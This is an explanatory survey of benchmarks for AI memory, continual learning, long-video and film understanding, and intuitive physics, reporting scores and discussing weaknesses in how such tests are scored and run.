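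Answers to most BEAM questions can receive partial credit. Human annotators break the ideal answer into requirements, and a language model awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. For Marta's menu, the requirements might be that it contains no meat and that it treats fish as acceptable. A menu of lentils with a note that she avoids fish would meet the first requirement but not the second, and score 0.5 overall. Questions about the order of events are scored with a version of Kendall's tau.

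Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models, none of them among the strongest of 2025. At a million tokens, the models' average scores were 0.19 to 0.26 when given as much of the history as fit in the context window, and 0.27 to 0.31 with retrieval. Their own system, LIGHT, which adds recent turns and running notes to retrieval, scored 0.28 to 0.34. On questions about updated facts, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 0.275 at 100,000 tokens to 0.150 at a million when given the history directly, although its window can hold that many.

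All the methods did worst on contradictions, where no score exceeded 0.06. In a contradiction, the newer statement conflicts with the older one but does not simply replace it, as an update would. For example, Marta might say in March that she has never eaten oysters and in June that she ate them on her honeymoon ten years ago. The assistant should point out the conflict, so a program that always uses the latest note would fail this test even though it would pass a test of updates.

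### Learning a task and dropping old facts

The tests so far mostly measure whether a system remembers what somebody said. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, which also tests whether a system can learn a new task. They give the system each text in pieces, with an instruction to memorise it, and ask the questions at the end. In the learning tasks, the pieces contain labelled examples, such as sentences from bank customers sorted by what the customer wants. The system must then label new sentences or, in another task, recommend films.

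The forgetting tasks consist of long lists of numbered facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and the model is instructed to use the entry with the higher number. Some questions need a single fact, such as the country where a tool originated. Others need several linked facts, such as the place where somebody's spouse died, and any of them may have changed. The later facts are deliberately false, so a model must also set aside what it learned in training. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last three systems used GPT-4o-mini to answer.

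| System | Finding facts | Learning a task | Understanding a whole text | Dropping old facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, long context | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long context | 59.7 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, long context | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |

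With GPT-4o-mini, searching a memory store worked better than reading the text directly for finding a fact, but worse for learning from many examples or understanding a whole book. A search returns only a few pieces of text, which is too little for a task that depends on thousands of examples. Mem0 did worst throughout, presumably because its condensed notes left out much of the information needed to answer the questions.

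Almost every system did badly at updating a chain of facts. GPT-5-mini got 28% right, and no other system got more than 7%. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% when the list was 6,000 tokens long, which shows the task is possible, but it scored 14% at 32,000 tokens. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of 2026 may well do much better.

### What the scores of 2026 are worth

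There appear to be no independent scores for the leading models of 2026 on any of these tests. The published figures come from developers testing their own systems. *MemBuilder*, from Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University, reports 84.23% on LoCoMo. *Agentic Context Management* (2026), from the memory company Maximem, reports 93.2% on LoCoMo and 92.0% on LongMemEval. If these numbers hold up, plain recall from conversations of this size is close to solved, but there are several reasons to be careful with them.

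Many developers leave out the test questions that a system should decline to answer. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) drops the adversarial ones and keeps 1,540. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) also drops them, on the grounds that most rival methods do not support them. The practice was still standard in October 2026, when *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) used the same 1,540 questions. The omitted questions make up more than a fifth of the test and are the ones that would reveal whether a system makes things up.

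The scoring also has problems. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), LoCoMo's original scorer rewards matching wording, so a correct paraphrase may lose credit, and it mishandles questions whose reference answer is blank. The developers have a stake in this criticism, since their own system scored 8.8% on part of LoCoMo. Many teams now use a language model as judge instead, but the scores then depend on which model they choose. For its LongMemEval run, *Eywa* (2026) used GPT-4o to write the memories, answer the questions and mark the answers.

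Maximem concedes that changing the model that writes the answers can change a score by several points. The memory company SuperMemory, for example, reported scores from 81.6% to 85.2% for one system, depending on that model. *Eywa* presents other systems' LoCoMo scores only as context, because the teams used different models, judges and amounts of retrieved text. In *MemBuilder*, Shen and colleagues used the same answering model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for all the memory systems they ran themselves, so that part of the comparison is more informative than most. They had no code for one rival, Memory-R1, and copied its scores from its own paper.

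*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) goes further in this direction. It runs LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM through one procedure, tests each model with and without the paper's memory manager, and counts timeouts separately from wrong answers. An outside group could settle many of these disputes by applying the same design to several vendors' products. LoCoMo would be the least useful of the three for this because its conversations now fit easily in a model's context window, and the REMem study found that simply reading them works almost as well as searching an elaborate graph.

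### Weights that change during use

Google Research has tried to give models something closer to a fast memory. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, places a small memory module beside a larger core model. The core stays frozen, but the module changes its own weights immediately when an input differs from what it predicted. If Marta repeated that she was a vegetarian, the module would change little, but it should change more if she asked about mussels.

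This takes less computation than an enormous context window, and the frozen core protects the model's general knowledge. But surprise is an imperfect guide to importance, since a user might mention a nut allergy in an unremarkable sentence about lunch. The module is also small, so new updates may still overwrite older ones. A company would need a separate copy for each user so that Marta's diet didn't affect other people's menus. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, takes the comparison with the brain further by letting different parts of a model update at different speeds. A convincing test of either design would run for months and check both the new material and the old. Finding a fact in one very long input is a much weaker test, because ordinary models can do that with frozen weights.

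*MemBuilder* uses weight changes for a different purpose, to teach a model to keep better notes. Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on 100 long chat histories from LongMemEval. For half of them, it first imitated notes by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the rest, it tried several ways of recording each session and received a reward based on how well another model could then answer questions from the notes.

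The trained model's notes led to better answers on LoCoMo than Claude's own notes did, although LoCoMo's conversations are between two people and none of them were in the training data. The model's weights hold the skill of deciding what to write down and how to revise it, while facts about the user stay in the store. Because the training took place before release, the system collects more notes as it is used but doesn't get better at writing or revising them.

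### Whether notes amount to learning

Researchers disagree about whether a system with frozen weights and good notes is learning or only making up for an inability to learn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the problem may be less difficult than it seems. The dispute also affects formal assessments of AGI, such as GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage under one definition.

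*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes a system's response to a task q as f(θ, M, q), where θ stands for the weights and M for the outside store. It defines continual learning as using feedback on past tasks to choose θ and M so that the system does better on the next one. A system could meet this definition by changing θ or by changing only M.

The best argument for notes is that we judge people's learning by their performance. A new employee who stops making a mistake has improved, even if they check a notebook before each job. Models can also learn a good deal from text alone. In MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini sorted new sentences into categories with 82% accuracy after seeing labelled examples in its context window. Notes also have advantages over weights, because users can read, correct and delete them, and they survive when the company replaces the model. Nathan Lambert,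 a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more limited claim that models could transform the world without continual learning, which may be true even if notes are a poor substitute for it.

The best argument against notes is that much of a skill consists of small adjustments that nobody can put into words. A person who can drive learns to park in a tight space by trying it, and soon does it without thinking. A thousand pages of written advice would not have the same effect. A system that relies on notes also has to find and read them every time. Its hundredth attempt at a job starts from the same weights as its first and may take more computation because there are more notes to read, while a practised person gets faster.

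An experiment could decide between these views. Researchers would let a system practise one kind of task for weeks, then test it on new tasks that need the same method but have different answers, so copying answers from its notes would not help. They would compare it with the same model without its notes, and with a version that had the same practice and could update its weights. If the system with notes kept improving for as long as the version that updated its weights, the claim that notes are only a stand-in would have little support. If it levelled off once the notes grew too long to use while the other version kept improving, the sceptics would be right about skill.

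MemoryBench comes fairly close to this design. Ai and colleagues took tasks from 11 existing datasets, including legal and academic ones, and split them into practice tasks and test tasks. During practice, a language model played the user and gave feedback, such as a written criticism, a "like" or a click on the copy button. Human annotators had difficulty telling its written comments from real people's. The memory systems, which included A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, made poor use of this feedback on the test tasks.

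This result is stronger evidence against the memory programs of 2025 than against notes in general. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might write better lessons and apply them more reliably. *MemoryArena* (2026) gives agents tasks that depend on information from earlier sessions, so they must both recall what they stored and act on it. Neither benchmark tests a system over weeks of practice, when a difference between improving its notes and improving its weights would be most likely to appear.

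## Following long videos and films

A feature film tests memory over two hours rather than weeks, but it presents events in pictures and sound, and viewers must work out which ones matter. In 2014 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with one in which a machine must watch and understand such material.

### A film instead of a conversation

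In the Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a machine tries to convince a human judge in conversation that it is human. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of the judges at one event by posing as a sarcastic thirteen-year-old from Odessa. It mostly dodged their questions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject. In a radio interview carried by WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called the Turing test "kind of a gullibility test".

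In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus recalled that he had instead proposed having a program watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White in *Breaking Bad* considered having his partner Jesse killed. Dodging such a question does not help, because the story contains an answer. Marcus also had comedy in mind from the start. Slashdot's *Replacing the Turing Test* quotes him as saying that no program at the time could watch *The Simpsons* and tell people when to laugh.

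The idea returned in December 2024 as one of ten tasks in a bet between Marcus and Brundage on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. (Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI.) The system must watch a mainstream film that it has not seen before, without reading reviews, and then do four things:

- follow the plot twists
- know when to laugh
- summarise the film without giving away spoilers or making anything up
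- answer questions about the characters, their conflicts and motives, and how these changed

The conditions about unseen films and reviews guard against contamination.

### How a model takes in a film

Most films run at 24 frames per second, so a two-hour film has 172,800 frames. Models rarely process them all. Usually the harness picks frames at regular intervals, a visual encoder turns each frame into tokens, and the language model processes the tokens together with the question. At one frame per second, the model gets 7,200 frames, or about 4% of the total.

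Google's developer documentation gives 258 tokens per frame for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, at its standard resolution. The film would then take

7,200 × 258 = 1,857,600 tokens,

which is nearly twice what fits in the model's context window of about a million tokens. A low-resolution setting uses 66 tokens per frame and reduces the total to 475,200. Sound adds 32 tokens per second, or 230,400 for the whole film. The low-resolution film with its soundtrack therefore comes to about 706,000 tokens and fits.

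Skipping frames is hard to avoid even with much larger context windows. *Infinite Video Understanding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one minute of video at the full frame rate can easily produce over a million tokens. That implies about 700 tokens per frame, which is generous. But even at 66 tokens per frame, a two-hour film would come to 11.4 million tokens, and the largest windows the paper mentions hold 10 million.

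Suppose a thief in the film takes half a second to slip a letter into another man's pocket. Sampling one frame per second gives a 50% chance of capturing the movement, and sampling one frame every five seconds gives a 10% chance. Even a frame that captures it shows only a hand at a pocket, so the model has to infer from other evidence whether the thief was putting something in or taking something out.

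In practice, models often receive less than one frame per second. *Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on videos that average about ten minutes, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only 50 frames per video, or about one every 12 seconds. The largest Qwen3.5 model, from Alibaba, scored 30.6 with 64 frames and 39.1 with 512. However, two smaller models from the same family scored slightly lower with 512 frames than with 64, so extra frames help only if the model can use them.

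Sampling also affects which questions get into a test. Under the *Video-MME-v2* guidelines, an action the model has to count should not be so fast that a low sampling rate would miss it. This is fair to the models, but the scores therefore provide little evidence of how well systems follow quick events.

Many models do not process sound and receive subtitles instead, which keep the words but lose the tone of voice, the music and the pause before a punchline. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which can process the soundtrack, scored 38.2 on frames alone and 49.4 with sound. Fu and colleagues attribute this gain to its ability to use audio directly. But GPT-5, which received the words as text, improved by nearly as much, from 26.4 to 37.0, so most of Gemini's gain may come from knowing what people said.

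### Searching a record of one's own day

Recordings from wearable cameras pose problems of both memory and video understanding. Ego4D, which Facebook's AI researchers and a group of universities released in 2021, contains more than 3,000 hours of such first-person video, showing activities such as cooking, shopping and repairing things. Its "episodic memory" tasks take three forms. In the first, the system receives a picture of an object, such as a pair of scissors, and must find when and where it last appeared. In the second, it receives a question, such as "Where did I put the scissors?", and must return the stretch of video that shows the answer. In the third, it must find every time the wearer did a certain thing, such as washing their hands.

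For questions in words, the score depends on how much the stretch of video the system returns overlaps with the correct one. If the correct stretch runs from 50 to 70 seconds and the system returns 40 to 60, the two share 10 seconds and together cover 30, so the overlap is 1/3. The usual thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5, so this answer would pass at 0.3 but fail at 0.5.

These tasks cover Tulving's "what", "where" and "when", and the events happened to the person asking. But the system can consult the recording when it answers, much as some players in *EMemBench* could consult the log. The tasks therefore test whether a system can find an event in a video that someone else kept, but not what it would have kept itself.

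Longer recordings make that choice unavoidable. EgoLifeQA, a 2025 question set that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses six first-person recordings that average 44.3 hours. At one frame per second and 66 tokens per frame, the images from a recording of that length would take about 10.5 million tokens. An assistant that watched for a month would have to store notes or compressed images and discard the rest, as text-based memory programs do. However, most EgoLifeQA questions rely on short clips cut from the recordings, so it tests this less than you might expect from their length.

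### From clips to whole films

In 2023, researchers were testing models on very short videos, such as the clips in MVBench, which average 17 seconds. Video-MME, from 2024, has 900 videos and 2,700 questions. Its videos range from under two minutes to an hour, according to Epoch AI's *Video-MME*, and researchers can test models with or without subtitles and sound.

Top scores on the older benchmarks became so high that Fu and colleagues built a successor to Video-MME. The new benchmark's 800 videos are shorter, averaging 10.4 minutes, and almost all run under 20 minutes. It is harder because of its questions and scoring. Each video has four related questions with eight options each, so guessing gets one question in eight right. The questions have three levels, which are identifying what is on screen, following changes over time, and complex reasoning, including about plot twists and people's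 intentions.

In some groups, the four questions test one ability in different ways. If the model gets N of them right, its score for the group is

(N/4)².

Two right answers earn 0.25 instead of 0.5, and three earn about 0.56. Pure guessing would average about 4 points out of 100. In other groups, the questions form a chain of reasoning. If a character fakes his own death, for example, the model must first identify the signs of death, then the details that don't fit, then the purpose of the deception, and then what really happened. Only right answers before the first mistake count, so a model gets no credit for guessing the ending after missing the clues.

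People scored 90.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 49.4. The gap is smaller in ordinary accuracy, where people scored 94.9% and Gemini scored 66.1%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from February 2026, was the second-best model, with 43.3, while LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model from 2024, scored 9.7. Gemini's score fell from 64.0 on the lowest level to 40.6 on the highest, while people's fell from 94.8 to 87.9.

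Two features of the method probably widen the gap. The people who set the human score also reviewed the questions, so they knew the material better than an ordinary viewer would. The question writers also used Gemini 3 Pro itself to find and revise questions that were too easy, which may have lowered its score. Neither seems likely to account for a 41-point gap. Fu and colleagues argue that Gemini's score declines across levels because early errors in perception carry over and spoil later reasoning, but harder questions would produce the same decline without this effect. A better test would give a model the correct answers to the perception questions and check whether its reasoning improved.

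*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) introduces Movie Facts and Fibs, a benchmark based on 53 whole films. The films average 88 minutes, and all are out of copyright and most are obscure. The researchers watched them and wrote 868 pairs of statements about events a viewer would remember, such as turning points and changes in how characters feel. One statement in each pair is true, and the other is a slightly altered, false version. An invented example of a pair is "The girl forgives her teacher before the fire" and "The girl forgives her teacher after the fire."

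The model judges each statement separately and gets credit only if it judges both statements in a pair correctly. A model that always answered "false" would judge half the statements correctly but earn no credit, while random answers would get 25% of the pairs right. Aria, an open model, was given the pictures but no subtitles and got 50.0% of the statements right but only 2.5% of the pairs.

Human viewers got 84.1% of the pairs right, compared with 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.3% for the open model InternVL3 and 49.8% for GPT-4o. The viewers saw each film once and answered from memory, without notes, while the models had frames and subtitles from the whole film in their context windows. Only the viewers had sound, but on balance the conditions probably favoured the models.

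*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the kind of question Marcus had in mind. Its questions are about what characters believe and how they come to trust or distrust one another in 94 films released in 2023 or later. One question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed since Wade recruited him. A good answer has to connect three scenes: at minute 35 Wade promises that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world, at minute 61 he admits he is not sure, and at minute 112 Logan sees the agency refuse.

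The answers are written paragraphs, which are scored against a list of claims. Language models use each film's screenplay to write the questions and the list of claims for each answer. Some claims are essential, and others provide background that the answer may omit but must not contradict. Another model checks which claims the answer states, omits or contradicts. Recall is the share of essential claims that the answer states. Precision is the number of listed claims it states, divided by the number it states or contradicts. If an answer states two of four essential claims and contradicts one, its recall is 0.5, its precision is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.57.

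Shaar and colleagues tested only open models. The best result from actual video was an F1 of 0.304, from Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which was given subtitles and one frame every five seconds. The same model scored 0.44 on questions about a character's false belief but 0.19 on questions about the order in which a character learned several facts. The questions about order also required more claims, from scenes further apart, which may explain part of the difference.

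Even with the full screenplay, the best model scored only 0.544, leaving out nearly half of the essential claims. This suggests that seeing the film is only part of the difficulty. But some of the lists contain mistakes. When two people checked a sample, both judged only 80.4% of the claims to be factually supported. A model may also omit a claim because the question doesn't make clear how much detail it calls for. There is no human score to show how many of the claims an attentive viewer would mention.

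### What models can answer without watching

Video tests also have shortcuts. The subtitles may contain the answer, the model may know the film from training, or the wording of the question may give the answer away. The simplest control is to remove part of the input and test again. Zaranis and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Movie Facts and Fibs. The scores are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

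| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Score |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia synopsis of the film | 27.9 |
| Frames from the whole film | 37.9 |
| Title and year of release only | 45.4 |
| Subtitles | 58.9 |
| Frames and subtitles | 63.8 |

Gemini did better when it had only the film's title and year than when it had pictures from the whole film. Zaranis and colleagues chose obscure films so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge, but Gemini's training data evidently included information about many of them. Gemini's near-chance score when it had only a synopsis is evidence against the other explanation, that the wording of the statements gives the answers away. However, a model that relied strictly on the synopsis might reject any statement the synopsis didn't cover, true or false, and that would also produce a low score. Testing Gemini on the statements alone would help separate the two explanations.

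Most of what the model gained from the film itself came from the subtitles. Adding the pictures raised Gemini's score by only 5 points and GPT-4o's by 1, and several open models did worse with the pictures than with subtitles alone. This could be because old films tell their stories mainly through dialogue, or because the models fail to find the right frames among thousands.

Another experiment supports the second explanation. For about a hundred pairs that depend on a single scene, the researchers had marked the part of the film that shows the answer. When Gemini received frames from that part only, along with the subtitles, its score on these pairs rose from 59.4 to 74.0. Five open models also improved with the marked scenes. The pictures therefore contained useful information, and the models could use much more of it when they didn't have to find the right scene themselves, as a viewer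 must.

On *LF-VideoQA*, the frames made a larger difference. Qwen3.6 scored 0.165 with subtitles alone, 0.099 with frames alone and 0.304 with both. A character's beliefs depend partly on what he witnesses, and subtitles do not show who was in the room. Written descriptions were a poor substitute for the frames. A model that described each ten-second stretch in words and then answered from the descriptions and subtitles scored 0.244.

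Programs could do well on some earlier tests using only written descriptions of the videos. Shaar and colleagues note that one program captioned the three-minute first-person clips in EgoSchema, gave only the captions to a language model, and beat the previous best score by 18 points. They add that on many long-video benchmarks a model can do well from captions, subtitles or even the question alone.

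Fu and colleagues tried to remove such questions by giving Gemini 3 Pro the questions without the video and dropping those it could answer. This filter is useful, but it catches only the questions that one model could answer at the time, and a later model with more knowledge may be able to answer others. Fu and colleagues also excluded classic films and chose mostly videos from 2025 or later to limit contamination.

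Another kind of control is to shuffle the frames, which keeps every picture but destroys the order. A model that scores just as well afterwards was not using the order. The *Video-MME-v2* guidelines apply this idea to question writing. For example, a question about how often a man lifts a weight should become unanswerable if the frames are out of order. This makes the questions more likely to depend on time, but a rule for writers is weaker evidence than an experiment. To know whether a particular model followed the order of events, somebody would have to run it on both the original and shuffled videos and compare the scores.

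### How close systems are to the film test

By the published scores, none of the tested systems is close to passing Marcus and Brundage's test. The evidence is best for the parts of the test about plot and character. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far more mistakes than viewers did about the main events of a film, and some of its errors were about what characters intended. Gemini 3 Pro is stronger, but it scored less than half as high as people on the hardest level of *Video-MME-v2*, which uses videos much shorter than a film. The leading closed models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but their scores on these three benchmarks do not appear to be available.

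Benchmarks cover motive fairly well. *Video-MME-v2* has questions about what people intend and feel, Movie Facts and Fibs has statements about causes and emotions, and *LF-VideoQA* is mainly about what characters believe.

Video benchmarks barely cover humour. One category in *Video-MME-v2* concerns how film techniques such as montage create effects like humour or suspense. Explaining why a scene is funny is easier than recognising when one is, because the question already reveals that the scene is meant to be funny. Researchers could test the harder ability by recording when a cinema audience laughs and comparing those moments with a model's predictions. A model given only subtitles and one frame per second would be at a disadvantage, since a joke may depend on a glance or a pause missing from that input.

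None of the three benchmarks tests whether a summary avoids spoilers. *LF-VideoQA* does nearly the opposite, giving its highest scores to answers that include every important development. To write a summary without spoilers, a system has to know which developments matter most and which of those a new viewer would want to discover for themselves. Researchers could test this by showing the film to people who have not seen it, only some of whom have read the summary, stopping before the twist, and checking whether those who read the summary predict it more often.

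The requirement not to make anything up is also poorly tested. Movie Facts and Fibs measures whether a model accepts false statements that others have written, not whether it writes its own. In *LF-VideoQA*, precision covers only the claims on the list. If an answer about Logan and Wade included an invented argument on a train, and nothing on the list mentioned or ruled out such a scene, the score would not change.

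Marcus and Brundage's bet allows roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task, which is more than benchmark conditions allow. A team could therefore process the film in segments without skipping any frames, keep notes on each character and have the system check its summary against the film. None of the results above comes from an effort on that scale.

Adding tools does not always help, though. Shaar and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 tools for searching a film, inspecting clips and finding out which characters were present. It scored 0.201 with them, compared with 0.304 when it received only the sampled frames and subtitles. A stronger model might use the same tools much better. The film test is best run on the day a film is released, because Gemini's score from titles alone shows how much a model can have learned about a film without being shown it.

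## Judging what could happen in a video

Most questions in film tests are about what happened, but viewers also know a good deal about what could have happened and what could not. Suppose a video shows a cat walking along a kitchen worktop towards a cup near the edge. A viewer expects the cup to fall, thinks it would have stayed put if the cat had kept to the floor, and would be astonished to see it sink through the worktop. Viewers make these judgments, which go beyond what the video shows, using intuitive physics, the everyday knowledge of how objects behave that people have without studying equations.

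A system can name events correctly without this knowledge. In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) point out that a model may use patterns in text to answer a question about pouring or a collision, yet fail to find when or where the event happens in the video. Researchers have therefore built tests that a system can't pass with a good description alone.

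### Collisions on a simulated tabletop

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, kept the pictures very simple so that the difficulty would lie in the reasoning. Their 20,000 videos last five seconds each and show cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop. A physics engine, which is software that calculates how objects move, produced the motion, so the researchers knew the right answers. There are four types of question:

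- Descriptive questions are about what the video shows, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends.
- Explanatory questions are about which earlier object or event is responsible for a collision.
- Predictive questions are about what happens next. The engine ran for seven seconds, and the two unseen seconds supply the answers.
- Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened without one of the objects.

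Descriptive questions need a one-word answer. The other questions offer up to four options, any number of which may be right, and a system gets credit only if it judges every option correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by random guessing, by the neural network that did best on the counterfactual questions (a version of MAC), and by the researchers' own system, NS-DR.

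| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| MAC | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

NS-DR combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules applied to a list of objects and events. Suppose the question is whether the red sphere would have hit the blue cube without the grey cylinder. One network finds the objects in each frame. A second, which has learned how objects move, predicts their paths with the cylinder removed. A third translates the question into a short program that checks for a collision between the sphere and the cube, and ordinary code runs it. NS-DR therefore changes one fact and recomputes what follows, much as one would with a structural causal model.

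The two systems were less than two points apart on descriptive questions but 17 points apart on counterfactual ones. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to the neural networks having no component that models how objects move. However, NS-DR also had extra help in training, including 1,000 example programs. It still got more than half of the counterfactual questions wrong, which Yi and colleagues explain by its difficulty predicting motion over longer periods.

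*Aloe*, a neural network described in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), soon overtook the symbolic system, scoring 75% on the counterfactual questions. Its developers noticed that a system can answer some of these questions by describing the video it saw, because removing an object that never touched anything changes nothing. On the harder questions, where the removed object does collide with others, Aloe scored 59.8%. That is well above chance, but it shows that the easier questions had inflated the overall score.

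Researchers still use CLEVRER. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) claims that another system combining symbolic and neural parts gets the best results on all four of its question types, so Aloe did not settle which of the two approaches works better.

### Possible and impossible clips

Psychologists cannot ask a baby whether an event is possible, so they show it possible and impossible events and measure how long it looks at each. A baby that looks longer at the impossible event presumably expected something else. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, adapted this method for AI systems. Their benchmark, from Meta, has 1,416 realistic computer-generated clips of about ten seconds and tests four principles:

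- permanence, that objects still exist when out of sight
- immutability, that objects keep their shape and structure
- continuity, that objects move along unbroken paths
- solidity, that objects cannot pass through each other

The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it.

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | possible | impossible |
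| No brick | impossible | possible |

A system that treated the brick as a sign of trouble would be right about only two of the four clips, and so would a system that looked only at the ball's path. To get all four right, a system has to relate the path to the brick.

Three people rated how plausible each clip was, and Bordes and colleagues used the majority view. They asked chat models such as Gemini whether each clip was plausible. Predictive models, which are trained to fill in or continue videos, do not answer questions, so the researchers measured how far each prediction was from what the clip went on to show. They call this error "surprise", and it should be larger for impossible clips. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would score 50. The older IntPhys test uses much simpler scenes.

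| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 (predictive) | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA (predictive) | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Cosmos-4B (predictive) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predictive) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |

The held-out set has 344 clips, and Meta keeps the answers private. Gemini scored 56.1%, or 193 right answers, while guessing would give 172 on average. Guessing would score within about five points of 50% in 95% of attempts, so Gemini's score is only slightly above that range. The scores on the main set are somewhat inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

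Bordes and colleagues suspect that the poor results come from limits in short-term memory. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, so a system has to keep track of what is behind a wall or out of the camera's view. That is plausible, but the scenes are also more varied and realistic than the old ones, and the experiments do not separate these causes. Too few frames seems a less likely explanation. Gemini's software takes only one frame per second, but the researchers lengthened the clips to compensate, and most chat models did worse when they received more frames.

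*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that the best models were still only slightly above chance in October 2025. Studies from 2026 have found the same weakness in models built for video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to separate possible from impossible clips. Every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%, even though the probes learned from labelled examples. No IntPhys 2 scores appear to have been published for the leading chat models of late 2026, so nobody can tell from public evidence whether they are still near chance.

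### When both answers must be right

A score of 55% on single clips is hard to interpret, because guessing alone would earn about 50%. Meta released another benchmark with IntPhys 2, Minimal Video Pairs (MVPBench), whose scoring addresses this problem. Each example has two very similar videos and one question, and the right answer for one video is wrong for the other. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, according to Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025).

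Suppose the question is whether a woman puts the lid on a jar or takes it off. She puts it on in one video and takes it off in the other. A model that guesses independently for each video gets both right with probability

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4,

so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. A model that recognises a jar and a lid and says "puts it on" both times does even worse. It gets half of the single answers right but none of the pairs.

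Movie Facts and Fibs applies the same rule to pairs of statements about one film. Changing the video but keeping the same question also prevents the wording from revealing the answer.

Guessing earns 25% only when a system must answer two questions correctly and each has two possible answers. Bordes and colleagues compared a predictive model's surprise at two clips and counted the result as correct if surprise was higher for the impossible one, so guessing earned 50%. A stricter test could use their sets of four clips and require a system to classify all four correctly, in which case guessing would earn one in sixteen, or about 6%.

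### Questions about real activities

Computer-generated clips give researchers control but leave out most of the clutter of ordinary life. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses real first-person recordings of activities such as cooking, basketball, rock climbing and bike repair. Human annotators wrote the questions, and language models helped produce the wrong options. To remove questions that could be answered without the video, the researchers gave the questions to a language model without the clips and dropped those it answered correctly in both of two versions, which were about 39% of the total.

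The final test has 793 questions with five options each. Each pair here has two versions of the same question about the same clip, with the options reordered and the wrong ones reworded. A model must get both right to score, so guessing independently on each would earn 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. This tests whether a model's answer is stable, not whether it notices a difference between two clips.

The table gives percentages for the two commercial models, people, and PerceptionLM, the open model that did best on non-descriptive questions.

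| Question type | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | PerceptionLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: what happened | 76.0 | 64.6 | 51.7 | 90.6 |
| Anticipation: what happens next | 45.2 | 37.0 | 41.8 | 83.5 |
| Planning: steps towards a goal | 68.8 | 53.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 |
| Counterfactual: what if something had changed | 49.5 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 76.6 |
| Hypothetical: what else could happen | 52.2 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 75.9 |
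| All questions | 61.7 | 51.0 | 50.1 | 84.8 |

Gemini scored about 15 points below people on descriptive questions, 27 on counterfactual ones and 38 on anticipation. The three models' counterfactual scores were within about two points of each other, which is too close to rank them with only 89 counterfactual questions.

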